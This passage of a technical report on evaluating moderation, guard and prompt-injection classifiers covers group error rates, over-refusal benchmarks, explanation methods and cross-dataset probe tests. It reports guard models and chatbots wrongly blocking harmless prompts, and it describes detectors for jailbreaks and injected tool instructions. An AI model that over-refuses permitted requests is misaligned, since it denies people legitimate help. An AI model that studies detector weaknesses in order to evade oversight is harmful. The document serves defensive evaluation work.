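Even these FPRs may be too low, because they are calculated as if every label were right. If an annotator wrongly labels a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and a classifier makes the same mistake, the classifier's error counts as a correct detection.

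Sap and colleagues therefore tested the annotators too. They gave 1,351 tweets to three groups. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw the likely dialect, and the third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. Annotators rated AAE tweets as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. The tweets were the same, so the difference must come from what the annotators were told. The lower figures aren't necessarily correct, since some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

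### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a standard set of tests for hate speech classifiers, based partly on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Of its 29 tests, 18 use hateful texts and the other 11 use harmless texts that resemble them. It leaves out types of text whose correct label people dispute, such as jokes. Five annotators checked each text, and the final set of 3,728 contains only texts for which at least four agreed with the intended label.

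They fine-tuned BERT on each of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues used, and also tested Perspective and another commercial filter, SiftNinja. This table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, except in the last two rows.

| Type of text | Correct verdict | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open expressions of hatred | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
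| Negated hatred ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Objections that quote a hateful statement | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| **FPR on all harmless texts (%)** | | 64.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 13.4 |
| **FNR on all hateful texts (%)** | | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 91.0 |

Perspective was the best of the four classifiers overall, but it misclassified nearly every negated statement. SiftNinja appears excellent at handling negation only because it labels hardly any text as hateful.

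Many of the tests repeat one sentence, changing only which of seven groups it names. On these tests, the first BERT classifier was 34.9% accurate for women and 69% to 74% accurate for every other group. The second was least accurate for disabled people, at 37.1%. Both started from the same network, so the difference probably comes from the training data. Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group.

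Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

*XSTest* (2023) applies the same idea to requests. It was designed to test whether chatbots refuse too much, and has 25 harmless questions of each of ten types. In some, an alarming word has an innocent meaning, as in "kill a Python process" (stopping a computer program). In others, the target is harmless, such as weeds in a garden. There are also 200 unsafe questions, which are minimal edits of the safe ones, for example with "a person" in place of "a Python process". A model that allows everything fails on these.

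*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a similar test, NotInject, for filters that detect prompt injection. Its developers looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, removed irrelevant ones in a second check, and had language models write harmless sentences containing the rest. The test has 113 sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three.

These are the trigger words in the results from *Safety Reconstructed* mentioned at the start. The paper's full figures should be read with some caution because the counts are small. Granite Guardian's FPR rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, which is an increase from 2 wrongly flagged sentences to 12. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4, and WildGuard only from 1 to 3, which could easily be chance. *CAPTURE* (2025) makes the test more realistic by putting the trigger words into prompts for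 particular applications, such as questions about films or shares.

The differences between guard models can be much larger on specialist topics. One set of harmless texts in *Poly-Guard* (2025) concerns the rules of a US state bar, which regulates lawyers. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 92.7% of them and Llama Guard 4 flagged 50.9%, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma flagged none. An FPR of zero is only impressive if the filter also catches harmful texts on the same topic, because a filter can easily do well on harmless texts by flagging very little, as SiftNinja did on HateCheck.

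### Error rates by group in current systems

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with queries from March to August 2024. The services have probably changed since then. On CivilComments, where the hate is mostly explicit, Perspective had a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.3% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 20.9%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, its FPR was 1.2% and its FNR 75.4%. Amazon's FPR was about 7% on both datasets, but its FNR rose from 8.1% on CivilComments to 51.9% on ToxiGen. This pattern is consistent with filters that depend on explicit words.

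Results for particular groups could be far worse than the averages. Google's service had an overall false positive rate of 39.1% on ToxiGen, but it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of those 400 texts were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%.

An error rate of this kind doesn't show which words are responsible, because texts about different groups differ in many ways. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also swapped identity words, using 25,738 pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from real posts. They measured how much the score differed between a word for a minority and one for a majority group. "Gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Words for Latino people mostly lowered scores slightly. Google's service showed no large effect for Muslims in this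 test, although the researchers had expected one from its error rates. They suspect that other words, such as "Islam", caused those errors.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found that four commercial services differed most in their treatment of texts about different sexual orientations. One of their measures, demographic parity, compares the share of texts flagged for each group, whether or not the texts are toxic. A gap could therefore mean that the services make more mistakes about one group or that the dataset contains more abuse of that group. They note that OpenAI might replace the version of its service they tested.

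The most recent audit avoids this problem by comparing identical sentences. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave HateCheck to four language models from Chinese developers, with an instruction to detect hate speech. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. The researchers then took the 421 templates that HateCheck repeats for all seven groups and calculated each group's excess error:

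Δg = average over templates of (error for group g − average error for the other six groups)

An excess FNR of 5 points means the model misses hate against that group 5 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. The gaps were clearest for statements about women. The researchers repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the instruction.

| Model | Group | Excess FNR, original instruction | Excess FNR with the definition |
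|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | Women | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | Women | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Women | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Hy4 Preview | Immigrants | 2.9 points | 6.7 points |

Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you" but not the same sentence about trans people. It explained that the first sentence expressed dislike of an individual. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed hate against women but caught it for another group, and its explanations differed in this way for 22 of them. Models' explanations don't always match how they reach a verdict, so this is only weak evidence of why the verdicts differed.

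Differences in false positive rate between groups mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates shared across groups, GLM's false positive rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for statements about Black people, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

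Language models' own refusals also vary with the group a prompt mentions. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people, its two highest rates.

### Shortcut, wrong label or disputed policy

Suppose a filter blocks a harmless tweet in African American English. It may have learned a shortcut because the training data contained too few harmless tweets in that dialect, and more data would fix this. More data would not help if the annotators labelled such tweets offensive and the filter learned to reproduce their labels, or if the operator's policy forbids all profanity and the person who calls the block an error disagrees with the policy.

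A label-preserving pair shows whether the filter depends on the feature, but not why. A filter can fail the same pair because its training labels were biased or because its training sample was unbalanced. To find out which, a developer can change one part of the training data and retrain. Dixon and colleagues changed the mix of texts without correcting any labels, and the gaps between identity words shrank by 29%, so at least that much of the problem came from the sample. To test the labels, a developer could have annotators relabel the same texts after being told the dialect, then retrain. Sap and colleagues showed that the labels would change, but they didn't train a filter on the new ones.

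Some apparent errors by a filter are really errors in the test. When Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of texts that the services had supposedly misclassified, they judged 10% of OpenAI's false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 13%. For Perspective, the figures were 13% and 11%. They judged 7% to 12% of the false negatives, depending on the service, not to be hateful. However, the two coders only partly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.6, even without the cases that one of them had marked as unsure. Rereading can therefore reveal doubtful labels, but it may not settle which labels are right.

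Disagreements about policy, unlike random mistakes, should be concentrated in particular kinds of text. Wang and Song found 26 texts that all four models got wrong, compared with about 3 expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." The models classified these texts as hate speech, but HateCheck doesn't. This looks like a difference in definitions, but shared errors alone wouldn't prove it, since networks can also share a shortcut, as those of Shah and colleagues did. One check would be to give the models the definition and see whether their answers change. Wang and Song did this only for the templates about the seven groups, so we don't know how it would have affected these 24 texts.

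The definition did affect the results for immigrants. It lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 began to miss hateful statements about immigrants. Its output gave the group's absence from the list as the reason, so that error comes from the policy. The definition does list sex, but the gap for women remained, so a missing definition can't be the main explanation for that gap.

Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different standard to women, but the wording may explain part of the gap. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Swapping the identity word can change what the sentence most naturally means, even though HateCheck gives both versions the same label. Larger edits are more likely to change the meaning. Achara and Chhabra had a language model paraphrase harmful comments, then checked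 samples by hand and found that 19 of 200 comments from one source and 16 of 100 from another were no longer harmful.

### Written tests and real traffic

One objection to all these tests is that real users write differently from testers. HateCheck's texts average 9 words, while the CivilComments texts in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues average 48. Every XSTest prompt is a single English question. HateCheck has also been public for years, so current models may have seen it in training.

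The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which studied detectors of prompt injection. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections. Adding hard negatives to the training data almost eliminated errors on the harmless prompts written for the test. The FPR on the public prompts stayed far above the target of 10%, however, and adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't bring it down to the target. A developer who had tested only on the written prompts would have wrongly concluded that the detector now rarely flagged harmless prompts.

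This fits the earlier argument that a classifier can learn the template of its hard negatives. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold on three kinds of detector, each trained five times, and no threshold combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with an FPR of 10% or less on the public prompts. They did not test whether hard negatives from similar public sources would work better.

The researchers selected prompts related to security, so their public prompts aren't a sample of ordinary traffic. An operator can't use tests made up of difficult cases to estimate how often a filter will be wrong in use. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 20% of harmless questions with alarming words, and one harmless prompt in 1,000 is such a question. In a million harmless prompts, the filter would wrongly block 200 of these questions, which adds only 0.02 percentage points to the FPR. The operator might not notice, but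 someone who often asks about poisonous plants would have one in five of those questions blocked.

Real texts have the opposite weakness, since they rarely differ in only one respect. A compromise is to edit real texts, as Hartmann and colleagues did for their 9,190 pairs. The changes in score varied more from sentence to sentence in these pairs than in the templates, because the rest of the sentence interacted with the identity word. Harmless texts from a filter's own traffic would be an even better starting point, but usually only the operator has them.

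## Explanations of single decisions: words, training examples and internal features

Once a filter has blocked a harmless text, developers can look for the cause of that text's score, whereas testers who write pairs of texts have to guess in advance what might confuse the filter. Developers may trace the score to a word, to the training examples that gave the word its weight, or to a feature inside the network, and all these explanations can be true at once. But an explanation that is accurate for one text may be a poor guide to how the filter will treat others.

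### Words

Suppose a linear filter gives "kill" a weight of +2.1, "Python" −0.6 and "process" −0.9. The other words in the question "How do I kill a Python process?" have a weight of zero, and b = −0.2. The score is

2.1 − 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.4

The sigmoid turns this into 60%, so a filter with a 50% threshold blocks the question. The simplest way to explain the score is to delete one word at a time and see how the score changes.

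| Deleted word | New score | After the sigmoid | Contribution of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% | |
| kill | −1.7 | 15% | +2.1 |
| Python | 1.0 | 73% | −0.6 |
| process | 1.3 | 79% | −0.9 |

Replacing a word keeps the sentence grammatical, but the result depends on the replacement. Replacing "kill" with "stop", which has a weight of +0.1, gives a score of −1.6, or a probability of 17%. With a replacement that has a weight of 2.0, the score would hardly change, even though "kill" contributes just as much to the original score. The negative weights also need careful interpretation, because a feature can get one just by correcting for a correlated feature.

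In a linear filter, each word's contribution equals its weight, so it is the same in every text that contains the word. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, and different explanation methods can give different answers. Suppose a filter adds 2 to the score if a text contains "kill", "poison" or both. Deleting either word from a text that contains both changes nothing, so the deletion method gives each word a contribution of zero.

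Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with word i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the score of a text containing only the words in S. "Kill" and "poison" each come first half the time, so each gets a value of 1. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible sets of words, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample. Most of these sets are unlike anything a person would write, so the filter's scores for them may mean little.

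LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many copies of the text with random words removed. It then fits a small linear model to the filter's scores for these copies, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. For the Python question, it would recover the three weights. For the text with "kill" and "poison", it would give each word a value between 0 and 1. That value depends on how strongly LIME favours the closest copies, and nothing about the filter determines how strongly it should favour them.

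Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. They need access to the inside of the network but take much less computation. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, give each word t the value

−∇L · e(t)

where e(t) is the vector that represents the word and ∇L is the gradient, with respect to that vector, of the loss for the label the classifier actually chose. A gradient describes only very small changes, and no word lies a tiny step away from "kill". It can also be close to zero for a word that matters a lot. If a filter's score is 8, the probability is already 99.97%, and small changes to any word barely move it.

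Integrated gradients, from a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, reduce this problem by starting from a baseline text x′ and adding up the gradients on the way to the real text x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). With an empty text as the baseline, the filter's output rises from 45% to 60%. "Kill" contributes +52 percentage points, "Python" −15 and "process" −22. With "How do I stop a Python process?" as the baseline, the change from "stop" to "kill" accounts for the whole 43-point difference, and "Python" and "process" contribute nothing. Both explanations are correct, but they measure the change from different baselines.

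Dividing a score among single words cannot express a rule about combinations of words. Consider the earlier example of requests to make a dog ill, make it well, stop it getting ill or stop it getting well. Suppose a filter scores the harmful combinations +2 and the harmless ones −2, and gives 0 if either key word is missing. The Shapley value of "ill" is then +1 in "make it ill" but −1 in "stop it getting ill". A developer who saw only the first explanation would expect the filter to treat "ill" as a sign of harm everywhere. Han and colleagues therefore argue that highlighted words suit tasks such as sentiment classification better than tasks where meaning depends on how words interact.

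### Training examples

Highlighting "kill" doesn't explain why the word has a weight of 2.1. A developer could remove one training example, train the filter again and compare the scores, but doing this for each of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of this retraining from a single trained classifier. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics.

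Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss. If one training example counts slightly more, by an amount ε, the minimum moves by about −ε·H⁻¹∇L(train). Here ∇L(train) is the gradient of that example's loss, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test text gives the influence of the training example on that text:

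influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would increase the loss on the test text. Removing one of the n training examples is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the loss should change by −influence/n.

For logistic regression, the influence formula contains the factor σ(−m), where m is the margin of the training example, so examples with large margins have little influence, as in max-margin training. Examples with unusual features have more influence, because few other examples constrain the weights on those features.

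Koh and Liang planted a shortcut to see whether the method would find it. Their data covered 20,000 diabetic patients, and the task was to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten, only 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the classifier then misclassified many children in the test data. It was hard to see why from its weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated the influence of each training example on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other example.

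The method can also help developers find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked all the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in that order would have uncovered the flipped labels sooner than starting with the emails that had the highest loss.

Han and colleagues used influence functions to look for shortcuts in a BERT classifier trained on 10,000 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They first checked the influence estimates by retraining the classifier without the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction. This lowered its confidence in that prediction by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

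One test pair came from HANS, where the sentences in each pair share their words. The classifier correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." But the training examples that most supported this prediction included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself, and none of those shown had much to do with the passive voice. The classifier may have reached the right answer by relying only on the shared words.

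Han and colleagues then measured how strongly word overlap was concentrated among the training examples that most influenced the classifier's decision, whether for or against it. The concentration was equally strong whichever verdict the classifier gave on a HANS pair, but only a fifth as strong for ordinary MultiNLI pairs. A developer who had studied only the HANS pairs would have overestimated how much the classifier relied on shared words in ordinary pairs. They also warn that finding a shortcut in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the classifier used it.

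Highlighted words and influential training examples don't always give consistent explanations. Deleting the word that most supported a verdict should change the list of influential examples more than deleting the word that most opposed it. Han and colleagues found this in sentiment classification but the opposite on sentence pairs. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which method was wrong.

### Influence estimates in large networks

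The derivation of influence functions assumes a bowl-shaped loss with training stopped at the bottom. This reasonably describes an activation probe trained with a penalty on large weights, but not a network with many layers. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow image networks but often wrong for very deep and wide networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the estimates often match retraining poorly, but are a good approximation of roughly what would happen if the existing network adjusted to the changed data while staying close to its old predictions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly concludes that influence functions predict only the effect of briefly continuing training on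 the changed data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports approximate influences for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Tests since then have given mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples until they answered harmful prompts. They checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example as the most influential on a harmful answer. For Llama 2, one standard method was right 95% of the time when half the training examples were harmful, but only 0.3% of the time when 8% were. Comparing the model's internal vectors for the two texts was right about 97.5% of the time in both cases.

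The comparison favours methods based on similarity, because the harmful examples are assumed to have caused the harmful answers, so any method that finds texts about harm scores well. A safety filter's training data also contains hard negatives, which such a method could easily confuse with harmful texts. When *DATE-LM* (2025) tested methods on data that included examples meant to teach safe behaviour, the methods mistook many of these for unsafe ones. Without such examples, the methods did about as well as the classifiers they were compared with. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) detected 250 harmful examples among 5,000 almost perfectly, but the other examples were ordinary instructions, so the result may overstate how well its method would work on a moderation dataset.

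In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim more directly. For each of four grammatical constructions, they trained one language model on all their data and another without the sentences their search identified as containing the construction. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the missing sentences must have mattered. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the construction.

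The best method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where ordinary keyword search reached 100%. Many of the other sentences it found were still relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts were harder, because when a model had learned that Paris is the capital of France, most of the influential sentences mentioned only one of the two places. Similarly, a list of influential examples for the Python question might contain texts about killing and texts about programming but very few about both, so a developer would have to guess which property mattered.

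In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate through every step of the training run to calculate more exactly how each example's weight affects the final output. They removed random sets of 1% of the examples from the training data of a 2-billion-parameter model, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after retraining. Earlier methods did no better than chance. But MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction it explains. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by measuring combinations of predictions in one pass and estimating the rest, though they tested this only on an image network and a language model with 92 million parameters.

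MAGIC also keeps the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so it explains one particular network. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how the data affects the whole range of networks that training could produce. A developer investigating why a filter wrongly blocked a text needs an explanation of that particular network, while someone deciding what to add to the training data before the next version needs to know the effect across the range. This is because D'Amour and colleagues' 100 classifiers differed a lot on HANS despite having the same fine-tuning data.

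Even an exact result for one training example can be misleading. If a dataset contains a thousand copies of a text, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might reverse the classifier's decision. Word deletion has the same problem with "kill" and "poison". Developers can retrain an activation probe with little compute, so they can remove whole groups of texts and measure the effect directly. For a large guard model, influence scores are more useful for choosing which few groups to test by retraining.

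### Internal features

A network represents a text as a long list of activations, and researchers often look for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. To find a direction for harmfulness, they might subtract the average activations for harmless texts from the average for harmful ones, or train a linear probe to separate the two groups. Projecting a new text's activations onto the direction estimates how strongly the concept is present.

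A direction found this way may represent something else that differs between the two sets, such as alarming words. The network may also contain information it doesn't use, as Du's image classifier did. If the probe is itself the safety filter, we know its direction determines the verdict, but we still don't know what the direction represents.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes as a hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, then rebuilds x from that list:

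f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the total size of the feature activations, so only a few features are active for any one text. People or language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

An activation probe computes w·x, so its score splits neatly into contributions from the features. If dⱼ is the column of W_dec for feature j, then

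w·x + b = Σ fⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·b_dec + b + w·(x − x̂)

Suppose the constants add up to zero, a feature for ending a life contributes +1.2 to the Python question's score, and a feature for running software contributes −1.4. The features add up to −0.2, but the probe's actual score is 0.4. The last term, which comes from what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, must therefore be 0.6. An explanation that listed only the named features would leave this term out and get the verdict wrong. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) sets up a check for whole language models by passing x̂ through the remaining layers to see what the model predicts.

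Features can be faulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that they may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another. Absorption could happen because each active feature adds to the penalty. If there are separate features for weapons and guns, the autoencoder may reduce the penalty by activating only the guns feature for texts about guns. A developer who watched the weapons feature would wrongly conclude that those texts didn't mention weapons. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) found that how well features separate depends on design choices that seem incidental, and advises caution about explanations based on a single feature. The descriptions of features are also uncertain. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoids choosing features by their automatic descriptions because the techniques for producing them are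 too limited.

*SAFER* (2025) applies an autoencoder to a reward model, which is closely related to a guard model and scores replies so that developers can train a chatbot. It selects the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected replies to safety-related prompts, then uses GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety. Only features rated 5, the top score, count as safety features. A feature could pass both steps without affecting the reward, for instance if it detects apologies and the preferred replies happen to contain more of them.

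To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. They can subtract its contribution, replacing x with x − fⱼdⱼ, and run the remaining layers. They can also run the network on "How do I stop a Python process?", copy some of the activations into the run for "How do I kill a Python process?", and see whether the score falls. If it does, the copied activations carry information that affects the verdict. But the changed activations may be unlike those of any real text, and an unchanged score is hard to interpret because another feature may carry the same information.

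### Predicting the filter's behaviour

If an explanation is any good, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the filter will do next. Researchers call this simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it as

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

where accuracy means agreement with the classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes. The comparison without explanations is essential. If a filter allows 95% of the texts in a test, anyone can predict 95% of its verdicts by always answering "allowed".

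*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used two tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In one, people saw a new input with its explanation and predicted the output. In the other, they saw an explanation of the original input and predicted the output for an edited version, which is closer to what a filter's developer needs. LIME helped in both tests on tabular data. On text, none of the five methods clearly helped in both. Explanations that compared the input with typical examples helped people predict the effect of edits. People gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of methods that did not clearly improve their predictions, so developers' opinions of an explanation are a poor test of its usefulness.

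An explanation can also give away the verdict. "The filter blocked this text because it is dangerous" lets anyone predict the verdict on that text without describing the filter's rule. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) divides explanations by whether they reveal the verdict on their own, calculates the gain in prediction accuracy for each group, and averages the two gains with equal weight. If 900 explanations that reveal the verdict raise accuracy by 40 points and 100 others don't raise it, the ordinary average gain is 36 points and the adjusted one is 20. *ALMANACS* (2023) avoids the problem by giving the predictor explanations for ten similar questions, but not for the new question whose answer it has to predict.

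ALMANACS uses a language model as the predictor because testing people is slow and expensive, but it still calls human tests the gold standard. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models can make predictions in such tests without using the explanations. A model that has learned how filters usually behave could predict many verdicts this way, while someone new to the filter could not.

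*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes an explanation's generality, which is how varied the texts are for which it allows a prediction, from its precision, which is how often those predictions are correct. For example, "The filter blocked the Python question because it contains 'kill'" implies that the filter would also block "How do I kill the weeds in my garden?", but implies nothing about a text on dog walks. For the linear filter at the start of this section, the precision of this explanation depends on the other words in the texts. "Kill" alone brings the score to 1.9, so the filter would allow a text with "kill" if the other words contribute −1.9 or less in total.

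Filters A and B from the start of the report show why explaining a single score isn't enough. For the question about secretly poisoning a neighbour's dog, an explanation of either filter's score would list the alarming word and the harmful request as reasons to block, which would look sensible. A developer who saw only filter B's explanation would have little reason to suspect that the filter also blocks the worried dog owner.

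To find such a pattern, developers have to compare explanations across many texts, including harmless texts with alarming words and harmful texts without them. They can then test the suspected rule by writing new pairs of texts and checking the classifier's verdicts. They can also give more importance to features whose relation to the label holds on unseen datasets, as the next section describes.

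## Tests on datasets the classifier has never seen

Developers usually set aside a random part of their labelled texts, train the filter on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This estimates how well the filter will do on more texts from the same sources. The texts that a service's users write come from a different source, so the estimate can be far too high for them.

The problem is worst when each dataset is wholly harmful or wholly harmless. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 harmful prompts from a hacking contest with 10,000 harmless office emails, then splits them randomly into training and test sets. A filter could classify almost every test text correctly by checking whether it begins with a greeting and ends with a signature. It would let harmful emails through, but neither training nor testing would reveal this flaw because neither set contains any harmful emails.

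Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, measured this effect on a large scale in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful texts include requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), prompt injections, and attempts to extract a password. He merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, which left six datasets with only harmful texts, five with only harmless ones and six with both. Some of the mixed datasets were also very lopsided. For example, BIPIA, a set of prompt injections in emails, code and tables, was 95% harmful. By the paper's counts, a classifier that could identify only which dataset a text came from, and always chose that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

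A text's source dataset is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes the advantage a classifier gets from training on data from the same source as the test data. For each dataset, the researcher trains a classifier on all the others and tests it only on that dataset. With 17 datasets this takes 17 training runs, which is easy for a linear probe but could take a great deal of compute for a large guard model. Researchers in other areas of machine learning were already using the method when Fomin applied it to attacks on language models.

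His linear probes read a model's activations at the end of the user's message. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell 8.4 points, from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. It fell 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. With random splits, AUC was above 0.99 on all four models.

The results for single datasets varied much more. This table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe. Only some of the datasets have an official test set, so only those allow a comparison with a probe trained on the same source.

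| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy when training included the source | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (prompt injections and ordinary prompts) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and ordinary prompts) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (prompt injections and ordinary prompts) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
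| SafeGuard (prompt attacks and ordinary prompts) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| InjecAgent (instructions planted in the output of tools) | 100% | | 98.9% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 100% | | 90.8% |
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests, some with context) | 100% | | 42.8% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 0% | | 99.6% |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples, and the deepset test has only 116 texts, so small differences mean little. The large differences would matter in use. For example, the FPR on office emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, so a company that screened its email with this probe would lose about one harmless message in six.

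A good result on one model also doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without being trained on that dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

LODO can still overestimate accuracy on new datasets, because another dataset may closely resemble the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the texts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these were harmless, so the probe had already seen some of the supposedly new harmless texts.

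Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found an even larger drop with less varied training data. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and accuracy on held-out texts from those two was above 98% for all seven language models tested. The same probes caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on many more sources, caught 91% of AdvBench. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that variety in the training data helps a lot.

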